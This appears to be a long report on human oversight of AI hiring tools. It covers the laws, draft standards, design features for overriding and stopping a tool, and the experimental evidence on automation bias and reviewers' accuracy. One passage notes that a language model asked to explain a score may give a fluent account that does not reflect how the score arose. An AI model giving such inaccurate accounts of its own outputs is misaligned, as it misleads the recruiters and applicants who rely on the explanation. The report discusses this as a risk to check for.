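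The laws differ most in how far that first review reduces the employer's duties. Suppose an employer recruits in California and Colorado, and its recruiters read every file but give some weight to the score. It has no duties under California's rules on automated decisions, but in Colorado it must give notice, explain each rejection and offer another review, just as it would if nobody had read the files. Colorado's approach protects an applicant whom a conscientious recruiter rejected partly because of a bad score, but it also gives employers less reason to have someone do the first review.

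| Law or policy | What triggers the duty | When the human acts | Who owes the duty | What they must document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations | A significant decision without qualifying human involvement | Before the decision, to take the tool out of scope; after it, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | The business that uses the tool | A risk assessment, kept for five years or as long as the use continues, whichever is longer |
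| Colorado's SB 26-189 | An output that materially influences a consequential decision | After an adverse outcome, on request | The deployer; the developer must supply information | Records that show compliance, kept for three years |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | An output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | During use, and after the decision on appeal | Federal agencies | Tests, an impact assessment and any waivers |
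| Canada's directive | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | Before the decision takes effect, at levels III and IV | Federal departments | A published Algorithmic Impact Assessment |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, including in hiring | During use, as a supervisor | Businesses that develop or offer the AI | Safety and reliability measures |
| China's Article 24 | Automated decision-making; the right to refuse covers solely automated decisions with a major effect | Not specified | The organisation that decides how to use the data | An impact assessment, kept for three years |
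| Brazil's Article 20 | A solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | After the decision, on request, but the reviewer need not be human | The controller | Records of data processing, and the criteria used if the person asks |

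## What must an analysis tool let its overseer do?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a high-risk analysis tool to let its overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It leaves the provider to choose nearly all the features that make this possible. In the recruitment example, the software company has to decide what a recruiter sees beside a score of 31 and what happens to the rejection letter if she disagrees with the score.

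Two non-binding documents come closer to turning these abilities into a list of features. A guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, using two invented cases, an insulin pump and a system that proposes welfare payments. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers 488 questions on the Act's technical requirements for companies that build recruitment tools on another company's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues wrote the questions with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and have not yet evaluated them in user studies.

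| What the law states: overseers can... | What guidance recommends or asks about | What a designer might infer for the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| understand the tool's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Information in language suited to each user (AESIA); guidance on unsuitable inputs (Punzi and colleagues) | A warning on the file itself when the tool may have misread a CV |
| remain aware of automation bias | A test mode with deliberate errors (AESIA); several possible outputs instead of one (Punzi and colleagues) | A score that stays hidden until the recruiter has noted her own first view |
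| interpret the output correctly | Examples of what would change the result (AESIA); help with nearly identical scores (Punzi and colleagues) | A range around each score, and reasons linked to passages in the CV |
| decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A person's approval of each action (AESIA); correction of misread data and rankings (Punzi and colleagues) | A changed decision that also changes the letter |
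| intervene or stop the tool safely | Immediate deactivation and a continuity plan (AESIA); a procedure for cases already processed (Punzi and colleagues) | A hold on unsent letters and a list of those already sent |

The features in the last column are inferences. A vendor can choose others, as long as recruiters can actually do what the first column describes.

### The European standard is still a draft

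A technical standard should eventually make it clearer how to meet the legal requirements. Harmonised standards translate such requirements into technical specifications, and providers can use them to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a reference to one, a tool that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

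Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, lists it in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) with a publication date of 7 August 2026 and a comment period until 7 October. AESIA's guideline, last revised in December 2025, still points readers to prEN 18229-1, which was then meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. The version of that draft that went out for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

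CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies agreed on exceptional measures to speed up this work, with a target of the fourth quarter of 2026. The oversight draft will probably miss that target, since the committee still had comments to deal with in October. A factsheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a related standard on quality management as published and all three parts of the 18229 series as still under development.

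The contents list that DIN published gives some idea of what vendors can expect. The draft has separate clauses on disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. It also covers how quickly an overseer must react, what to do when she is overloaded, and testing for automation bias. Such testing sounds more demanding than the Act's requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of this bias.

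The draft European standard sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. All three suit a supervisor who steps in when necessary. The list mentions technical means of preventing unreviewed outputs only for remote biometric identification. Spain's AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. A vendor could follow the European standard and still sell a tool that doesn't meet AESIA's recommendation.

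The international standard ISO/IEC 42105 is also a draft, and reached the enquiry stage in November 2025. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes it as guidance on human control and monitoring for organisations of all types. It builds on ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which covers more mechanical questions, such as whether an operator can observe a system's state and what resources it takes to transfer control to them. A vendor that also sells in Colorado or Canada may find the international guidance useful, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

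### The set-up screen: choices made before any score exists

Before a recruiter sees a score of 31, someone has decided what the tool predicts, which records it learns from and where the cut-off lies. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software makes many of these choices. An analyst uploads past hiring records and names the column to predict. The software cleans the data, selects variables, trains several models, ranks them by performance and recommends the top one, often with a cut-off.

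Each step can change who gets rejected. Suppose the records cover 5,000 past applicants, 600 of whom had a career break. Employment dates are missing for 240 of those 600, but for only 160 of the other 4,400. If the software deletes incomplete records, it removes 400 people, or 8% of the total. But the share of people with a career break falls from 12% to just under 8%, and the model has far fewer examples of them to learn from. An analyst who reads "400 incomplete rows removed" would not know that the deletions fell mostly on this group.

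Ranking models by accuracy can also mislead. If the employer hired 5% of past applicants, a model that rejects everyone is 95% accurate. Two models with the same accuracy can treat people very differently. If each is wrong about 10% of applicants, they may be wrong about different people, and so disagree about as many as 20%. Among 10,000 applicants, the choice between them could decide the outcome for 2,000.

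A person also has to decide what counts as fair, because the software cannot. If 30% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones are suitable for a job, a tool that selects exactly those people makes no mistakes in either group, but younger applicants are one and a half times as likely to get through. To equalise the two rates, the employer would have to turn away suitable younger applicants or accept unsuitable older ones. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis on AutoML in human resources, notes that common fairness measures conflict in this way whenever the groups differ to begin with, and that the right measure depends on the context.

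It would be pointless to make the analyst approve everything, since she would soon be clicking through dozens of prompts. A workable rule is to sort the choices by their effect on applicants:

- She should be able to **see** technical settings, such as how long the software trained each model.
- She should be able to **steer** the cleaning and the choice of variables, for instance by keeping incomplete records or dropping postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin.
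- A named person should have to **approve** what the tool predicts, the model, the fairness measure and the cut-off before the first application goes in.

What the tool predicts probably matters most. A model that predicts who was hired will reproduce past recruiters' preferences, including any dislike of career breaks. Predicting who did well after a year in the job is at least the right goal, though the model can learn only from people the employer hired.

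Existing AutoML products offer little of this, at least to people who aren't data scientists. Narayanan tested eight of them on public hiring data, working through their interfaces as a non-expert might. Four had a graphical interface (including DataRobot and Dataiku) and four required programming. Most gave users no meaningful way to override or adjust the fairness settings. Few showed alerts, and they did little to help users spot variables that stand in for a protected characteristic. Very few displayed results by demographic group or showed how much accuracy users would lose by choosing a fairer model.

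These findings come from simulated walkthroughs by one researcher, Narayanan, who chose graphical products with free or research versions, so paying customers may get more features. He names DataRobot and Dataiku among the companies that have been adding bias detection and audit trails. Part of the problem may be that an HR analyst would not find such features or know when to use them.

Visual analytics, which combines interactive graphics with computation, is a promising way to make these choices visible. An analyst can drag the cut-off from 50 to 45 and immediately see how many more people would get through, how the rates change by age and sex, and which files now pass. She can remove the postcode and see whose scores change. When the software recommends a model, she can compare it with the runner-up and open the CVs on which they disagree, since a few of these may be more informative than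 another decimal place of accuracy.

The same freedom lets her adjust the settings until the chart looks good for one batch of applicants. The tool should therefore check the final settings on data she has not used for tuning. In the example, the employer buys a finished tool, so the vendor's analyst would use most of this screen. The employer's staff need at least the part of the screen about the cut-off, and instructions that plainly explain the other choices.

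### The intake screen: files the tool cannot judge

Before scoring a batch, the tool should separate out the files it was not built or tested for. Punzi and colleagues ask vendors to state which languages, character sets, layouts and document lengths the tool can handle, and whether it can abstain from giving an output when it is uncertain or the input is unsuitable. The warning must appear on the file itself, because a general warning in the manual is of little use to a recruiter with a Greek CV in front of her.

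When a tool can't reliably score a case, it should pass the case to a person. Suppose it leaves 300 of the 10,000 applications unscored because they are scans or use an untested layout. At three minutes each, a recruiter can read them in 15 hours. But if the software records a missing score as zero and then sorts the list, all 300 end up at the bottom and get rejected. The tool should put them in their own queue and prevent the vacancy from being closed until someone has dealt with them.

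It is harder for a tool to give warnings about people than about documents. Punzi and colleagues also ask how the employer will learn that a CV comes from someone outside the groups on which the vendor tested the tool. The software can check an applicant's profession or level of seniority, but to check ethnic origin or disability it would have to hold or infer sensitive facts that data protection law discourages it from using. The vendor can avoid this by reporting test results for each group in the instructions, without labelling individual applicants. The employer can then decide whether the tool suits the people it expects to apply.

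### The case screen: reasons and uncertainty

The most useful thing an analysis tool can show a recruiter may simply be the original CV beside the facts extracted from it. If the tool skips the CV's second column and reports two years of experience instead of nine, she can see the error without knowing anything about machine learning.

AESIA recommends explaining the score in language that suits the reader, going from general information to particular details, and showing what would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). For the applicant with 31 points, the counterfactual might read: "With nine years of experience instead of two, the score would be 58." In the welfare example, AESIA also wants officials to see how consistently the system treats families with similar characteristics. A recruiter could likewise call up the five most similar applicants and their scores.

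Counterfactuals can be uncomfortable for the employer. If the smallest change that lifts an applicant over the cut-off is an earlier graduation date or removing a career break, the screen probably discriminates. That is a good reason to show such results to reviewers, even though they would be useless as advice to the applicant.

A bare score also looks more precise than it is. Suppose tests show that scores for reworded and reformatted versions of the same CV vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, an applicant who scores 49 has a 95% range of about 49 ± 1.96 × 4, or 41 to 57, which extends well above the cut-off of 50. When a recruiter compares two applicants, both scores vary, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. The scores would have to differ by about 11 points before she could be reasonably confident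 that the gap was more than noise.

Punzi and colleagues ask vendors how they tell recruiters when two scores are statistically indistinguishable. Vendors could show bands instead of exact ranks, because a list numbered from 1 to 10,000 can lead people to treat number 3,000 as better than number 3,001. The range measures only how stable a score is, so a tool could give the same applicant 31 points every time and still be wrong.

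### The decision control: an override that reaches the letter

The AI Act lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output separately, and each requires a different function in the tool. A recruiter who disregards a candidate's score decides as if it did not exist, so the tool must let her proceed without it. To override a proposed rejection, she must be able to replace it before it takes effect. When she reverses a rejection, the letter has already gone out, so the tool must reopen the application and help her tell the applicant.

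When the overseer overrides a decision, the new decision has to reach every system that uses the old one, including the interview calendar and any database from which the employer picks candidates for later vacancies. If she moves an applicant to "interview" at two o'clock but the letter system works from a list it copied at noon, the applicant still receives a rejection. A vendor can easily test this by overriding some dummy applications and checking which letters come out.

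She should also be able to correct the cause. Punzi and colleagues ask whether overseers can fix errors in the extracted data and adjust rankings, and not only in the exceptional cases the vendor foresaw. When she corrects the years of experience, the tool should recalculate the score and keep the old one visible. It should also offer to look for other CVs with the same layout, since some of them probably have the same error.

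Accepting the tool's proposal and overriding it should take similar effort. If the tool proposes rejecting an applicant, and keeping the applicant takes much more work, the reviewer has a reason to accept the proposal before reading the CV. Asking for a short reason in both cases removes that imbalance, although it takes longer.

Punzi and colleagues ask vendors whether they have some mechanism for learning from disagreements. Collecting overrides and having someone examine them before the next version is slower than feeding each one straight back into the model, but it is safer. Recruiters also make biased or careless decisions, and a model that updates itself from them may change in ways that nobody has tested.

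Under AESIA's guideline, the deployer chooses how much autonomy the tool has, and the provider builds the mechanisms for each level. The agency advises against letting a high-risk system act on its own when its actions can only be reversed afterwards, because the harm may be hard to undo. The software company could therefore set the tool to hold letters by default, so that they are sent automatically only if an employer chooses that setting.

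### The stop control: a safe state for unfinished work

Switching the software off is easier than dealing with the applications it leaves at different stages. For example, a supervisor might stop a recruitment tool because it appears to be marking down everyone with a foreign degree. At that moment, 4,000 applications might have no score yet, and 3,500 might have a score but no decision. Recruiters might have approved another 1,600 rejections but not yet sent the letters, while 900 applicants have already received theirs.

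The tool should leave the 4,000 unscored applications untouched and mark the 3,500 scores as suspect. It should hold the 1,600 letters, even though a recruiter approved them, because she may have relied on a faulty score. It should also list the 900 applicants so that staff can review their cases and reopen them if necessary. Punzi and colleagues raise this problem when they ask how a vendor handles cases processed before a malfunction stopped the system.

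Stopping a tool can cause harm. A patient whose insulin pump stops still needs insulin, which is why AESIA combines immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan for restoring the process. In recruitment, a pause of a few days does little harm, but if the employer fills the job in the meantime, the candidates on hold are in effect rejected. Stopping the tool should therefore also block the final appointment, or at least warn the hiring manager that thousands of files are still open.

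A supervisor will hesitate to press the stop button if it halts every vacancy in the company and only the vendor can restart it. She needs a way to stop one vacancy or one function, such as the automatic letters, and a clear procedure for starting again. The screen should also show her enough to judge whether stopping is justified, for instance a sudden rise in rejections among people with foreign degrees.

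### A practice mode with deliberate errors

AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether its staff notice. In the insulin example, the system shows the doctor an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one.

For recruitment, the employer could load 100 old applications and have the tool give a few excellent candidates scores in the twenties. The vendor builds the mode, and the employer uses it before launch and in training. AESIA wants it restricted to test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. But recruiters who know they are in a test are likely to read more carefully than they would when tired or rushed, so the results will tend to overstate how well they catch errors in live use.

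### What about cost, speed, secrecy and false explanations?

All this costs money. Just answering 488 questions at 15 minutes each would take 122 hours, or about three working weeks, and many of them also require tests. The cost is a heavier burden for a small vendor than for a large one, but a small vendor can spread it over all its customers, and Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". Some functions are also much harder to build than others. Showing the CV beside the extracted facts is ordinary software development, while the vendor may be unable to provide a trustworthy explanation of a language model's score.

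Speed is a weaker objection to human review in recruitment than in systems that must react within seconds, such as those that block card payments. Approval in advance may be impossible for those systems, and the draft European standard has a clause on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. A recruitment vendor could hardly rely on that clause, because filling a job takes weeks. The tool can still score 10,000 applications just as fast. The 350 hours of reading come from the decision to have a person review each proposed rejection, and a good review screen may shorten them.

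Trade secrets are more of an obstacle, and they may keep information from the vendor itself. If its tool runs on another company's closed language model, the model's developer has to give it only fairly general documentation. Punzi and colleagues explain that the fuller version, which covers the training process and the reasons for design choices, goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The vendor is still responsible for the finished tool. It can try to negotiate better access by contract, but a small company has little bargaining power against a large model developer, and the AI Office has not published the voluntary contract terms that the AI Act encourages it to draw up.

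Some explanation is still possible when the formula is secret. Anyone who can run the tool can remove one entry from a CV, score it again and see how the score changes. This requires no access to the model's internal workings, and it tells a recruiter something about one applicant's score without disclosing the formula. Someone who collected thousands of such results could begin to reconstruct the formula, so a vendor has reason to limit bulk use and to bind employers to confidentiality, but much less reason to hide from a recruiter why one applicant got 31 points.

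A false explanation may be worse than none. If the vendor asks a language model why it gave an applicant 31 points, the model will produce a fluent answer that may not describe how the score came about. Punzi and colleagues warn that such explanations may be unreliable and ask vendors to verify that an explanation accurately reflects the process behind the output.

Rescoring a CV can partly check an explanation. If the explanation attributes the score to a missing certificate, the vendor can add the certificate and run the CV again. If the score stays at 31, the explanation is probably wrong, though the certificate might still matter in combination with something else. A vendor whose explanations often fail this check should remove them and show recruiters the CV, the extracted facts and the range of the score. It could also switch to a simpler model whose points a recruiter can add up herself,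 and test how much accuracy is lost.

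## Do human reviewers catch the tool's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of a tool's errors, but they also overturn some of its correct results. In experiments, people usually perform better with an AI tool than without one. But when the tool is more accurate than the person, the two together tend to do worse than the tool alone.

### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose a tool decides 10,000 yes-or-no cases and gets a share e of them wrong. Reviewers correct a share d of the errors and wrongly reverse a share f of the correct results. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

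d × e > f × (1 − e)

If the tool's error rate (e) is 4%, it makes 400 errors in 10,000 cases. Reviewers who catch half of them (d = 50%) remove 200. If they also reverse 5% of the 9,600 correct results, they add 480 errors, and the total rises from 400 to 680. At one minute a case, the review takes about 167 hours.

These reviewers leave 95% of the correct results alone and wrongly reverse the other 5%. Because there are 24 correct results for every error, those wrong reversals outnumber the corrections. To avoid adding more errors than they remove, the reviewers could reverse no more than about 2.1% of the correct results.

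The same reviewers would improve the results of a tool that made more errors. The table keeps d at 50% and f at 5% and changes only the tool's error rate.

| Tool's error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 495 | 545 |
| 4% | 400 | 200 | 480 | 680 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |

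Review reduces errors only if more than half of all overrides are right. These reviewers meet that condition only if the tool is wrong in more than about 9% of cases. At an error rate of 4%, they override 680 results, and only 200 of those overrides (29%) are right. An employer can partly check whether its recruiters' overrides are right by looking at how applicants did in interviews after recruiters reversed the tool's rejections.

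The total counts every error equally, but errors in recruitment are rarely equally bad. Suppose recruiters review only the 7,000 proposed rejections, and the same three rates apply. The tool has wrongly rejected 280 people. The recruiters reinstate 140 of them but also let through 336 unsuitable applicants, so total errors rise from 280 to 476. The review halves wrongful rejections but adds 336 unnecessary interviews, so an employer should still want it if they consider a wrongful rejection more than 2.4 times as bad as an unnecessary interview.

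The arithmetic also works only if each case has a right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) questions whether this is true of fairness in hiring, where the software company and the employer's reviewer may interpret fairness differently and so disagree about whether an override corrected an error or introduced one. The paper concludes that, for now, only expert testimony can prove that automation bias has affected a decision.

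### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with an AI system outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If scores are normally distributed, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

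This average includes both gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a recruiter does with a score.

One set of experiments shows the split across tasks that used the same design and an equally accurate AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, so human involvement raised the error rate from 27% to 31%. When identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

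Most of the AI in those experiments predates today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the data. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

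The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20 but remains statistically significant. The three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so they may have missed some of the agents' mistakes. Still, two analyses of different studies and different kinds of AI found the same pattern. The newer analysis excludes simple predictive models, so it is the better guide for a language model that grades CVs, while the 2024 analysis is still the closer match for a conventional scoring tool.

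Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from the 2024 results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The table above suggests that outcomes would get worse overall only if reviewers became much less careful as the tool improved. If reviewers behave the same way with every tool, a better tool still leaves fewer errors after review, though the reviewed result is more likely to be worse than the tool's unreviewed output.

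There is some evidence that human reviewers catch a tool's errors, but how many they catch may depend on the tool's quality. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruiters' inattention when using AI. The more experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they did worse than inexperienced colleagues. An employer that buys a more accurate tool therefore can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors as before.

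### Are professionals better reviewers than volunteers?

Much of this evidence comes from people with no stake in the decision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks. Someone who labels hotel reviews online for a small payment has less at stake than a recruiter who has to work with the person she hires.

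The two meta-analyses differ on how much the type of participant matters. It made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 one, crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants did. Neither result shows that professionals are good at catching errors.

Evidence from real work is mixed as well. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected examples from policing and the courts. London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. They also often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County,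 Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors.

Professionals may follow a tool too readily in one job and distrust it in another. The London officers corrected few of their tool's errors (a low d), while the judges probably reversed many correct results from theirs (a high f). Training designed to fix one of these problems could make the other worse. If an employer urges its recruiters to challenge the tool more often, they may correct more of its errors but also reverse more of its correct results.

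### Do reviewers stop a discriminatory tool?

Errors that fall mainly on one group are a particular concern, because preventing discrimination is one of the main reasons lawmakers give for requiring human oversight. The largest experiment on this question comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

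The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that showed how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of tool: a "generic" tool that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, and a "fair" tool that ignored both.

The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Those in human resources earned more if the person they picked had solved more sums. About a third of all participants had no tool, a third had the fair tool and a third had the generic one. The researchers warned users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

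The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic tool as the fair one. They favoured women when they had no tool, showed no such preference with the fair tool, and discriminated against women with the generic tool. The generic tool also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair tool did not reduce bias by nationality.

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on overseers remaining aware of automation bias. In this experiment, people knew from the warning that the tool might lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced them. The screen also showed how gender and nationality had affected each applicant's grade.

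Yet the professionals often went against the tool's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following its advice. They therefore lost much of the benefit of the tool's accuracy, while their choices still reflected some of its bias.

The experiment was limited because participants saw six facts about each applicant and had no CV to read, so they could not find anything the tool had missed. Yet the 13 professionals interviewed afterwards saw their own value in being able to assess a candidate's particular situation. They also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the tool.

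The paper's explanation for the results is also debatable. It concludes that participants overrode the fair tool to suit their own preferences, but in its analysis those preferences influenced choices to the same degree with either tool or with none. The data are stronger evidence that people brought their own biases to the decision than that a tool changed how those biases affected it.

People may follow a biased tool much more closely in other settings. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people using a race-biased hiring AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

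Kaya and Bogers found a better result in real recruitment. They analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, the recruiter could look through an AI's list of suggested candidates before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs, or skip the list and search by hand. The researchers measured fairness by whether equally qualified men and women were equally likely to be selected. The AI's lists were less fair than those of recruiters working alone, and recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists.

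Recruiters at Jobindex can add people the AI overlooked, an advantage the professionals in the Commission's experiment did not have. The recruiters also don't see candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth or gender, which leaves less room for their own biases. An employer whose recruiters see every name and can only approve or refuse proposed rejections should not expect the same benefit.

The comparison wasn't randomised either. Recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the two groups of jobs may have differed from the start. Kaya works for Jobindex. The study measured fairness by gender rather than accuracy because Jobindex does not know whom the companies hired.

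### Does it matter where the advice comes from?

People also review a tool's suggestions before any score exists, as when an analyst accepts or rejects the variables that software recommends. Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) studied this kind of choice in *Guidance Source Matters* with 87 people recruited through a US university, most with a background in computing. Participants had to choose 5 to 15 of 33 variables for a report on what drives a company's sales.

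One group worked without help. The others could ask for up to ten suggestions, which the researchers attributed to an AI, a human expert, a group of analysts or nobody. Every set had seven relevant suggestions and three irrelevant ones, so only the label differed.

People checked suggestions more when they believed an AI had made them. After receiving suggestions attributed to an AI, the median participant interacted with the suggested variables 31 more times than before, compared with 14 when the suggestions were attributed to an expert and 12.5 when they were attributed to a group of analysts. Only the difference between the AI and the group of analysts was statistically significant. Participants also reported more regret about relying on the AI, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 for each human source.

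Narechania and colleagues counted interactions but did not report whether participants rejected the three irrelevant suggestions more often, so this apparently encouraging result does not show that they caught the tool's errors. Someone can open a variable several times and still make the wrong choice. For an employer, a record of clicks is therefore better evidence of activity than of judgement. Participants given unattributed suggestions also selected more variables, with a median of 10.5 compared with 6 for those without help. With only 17 or 18 people in each group, the study is too small to settle much.

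### Do explanations and better screens help?

Lawmakers and designers suggest explanations more often than any other remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, including one where the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after receiving an explanation of the algorithm and using it over several rounds.

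The 2026 meta-analysis is more encouraging, since people gained more from generative AI when its output came with explanations. But the gain was measured against people working alone, so it doesn't show that a recruiter given explanations would do better than the tool alone. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways from those without, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

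The mixed results make more sense if the benefit of explanations depends on how easily a reviewer can check them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task from scratch. A recruiter can check "two years of experience" against the CV in seconds but has no way to check "low predicted commitment". A confident explanation may only make that second claim more persuasive.

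The experiment in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) fits this account. People checked whether requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond, met a list of requirements. An AI assistant that supplied citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Errors fell by 48% in checking the debtor's address and by 62% in checking the balance of the debt, both of which a reader can look up once she knows where to look. The experiment compared them with people who had no assistant, so it shows that the assistant improved human review, but not that people improved on the AI.

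A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people the steps an AI system had taken. With the existing display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the system's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

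Saving time still matters when there are 7,000 files to review. But if an employer asks recruiters whether they like the new screen, they will probably say it works, because they will feel more certain. To find out whether they catch more errors, the employer has to test them on cases with known answers.

### Do judging first, training and lighter workloads help?

A more promising method is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the tool's output. Both Green and *Trusting the Tool* cite experiments in which this improved decisions or reduced over-reliance.

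People who make their own judgment first can still be swayed by bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public in an identification task. Participants gave an initial answer and then saw advice, some of which was wrong. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% or 9.0% of cases, depending on the sample. The study doesn't cover problems that people overlook because the tool doesn't flag them.

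The method is also slow, because the recruiter has to read the whole application before she gets any help from the tool, so the employer loses most of the time it hoped to save. It may be worth using for applications near the cut-off, or for a random sample to measure how often recruiters' assessments differ from the tool's when neither has influenced the other.

According to research that Green reviews, training can reduce some aspects of automation bias, but the bias persists even when people have been trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Sterz and colleagues also describe the benefits of training as inconsistent. Most of this research predates language models. Training that teaches how a particular tool fails may well work better than general warnings. For example, a recruiter who knows that the tool misreads two-column CVs can check those CVs more closely.

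Training also needs feedback. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of that experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. In recruitment, such data are always incomplete because employers see how the people they hired perform but learn almost nothing about those they rejected.

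Lighter workloads are probably a good idea, but none of the experiments above tested them. The professionals in the Commission's experiment judged 12 pairs of applicants, and the students chose variables for about 15 minutes. Even at one minute each, reviewing 7,000 proposed rejections would take a recruiter nearly three working weeks. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight fails if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. If so, short experiments overstate how many errors people catch in a long run of similar files. An employer could test this in its own records by comparing recruiters' accuracy at the start and end of the day.

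### Should people see only the uncertain cases?

Sending only uncertain cases to reviewers reduces both their workload and the number of errors that remain. Suppose the tool marks 1,000 of the 10,000 cases as uncertain, and these contain 200 of its 400 errors, an error rate of 20%. Reviewers with the same d and f as before correct 100 errors and add 40, so the total falls from 400 to 340, whereas reviewing every case increased it. At one minute a case, they need about 17 hours instead of 167.

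The gain from human review depends on whether the tool can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. If the 1,000 cases contained errors at the ordinary rate of 4%, the reviewers would correct 20 errors and introduce 48. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

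Uncertain cases may also be harder for people. If reviewers caught only 30% of the errors among the 1,000 cases and reversed 10% of the correct results, they would remove 60 errors and add 80. An employer should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on the kind of cases they will see.

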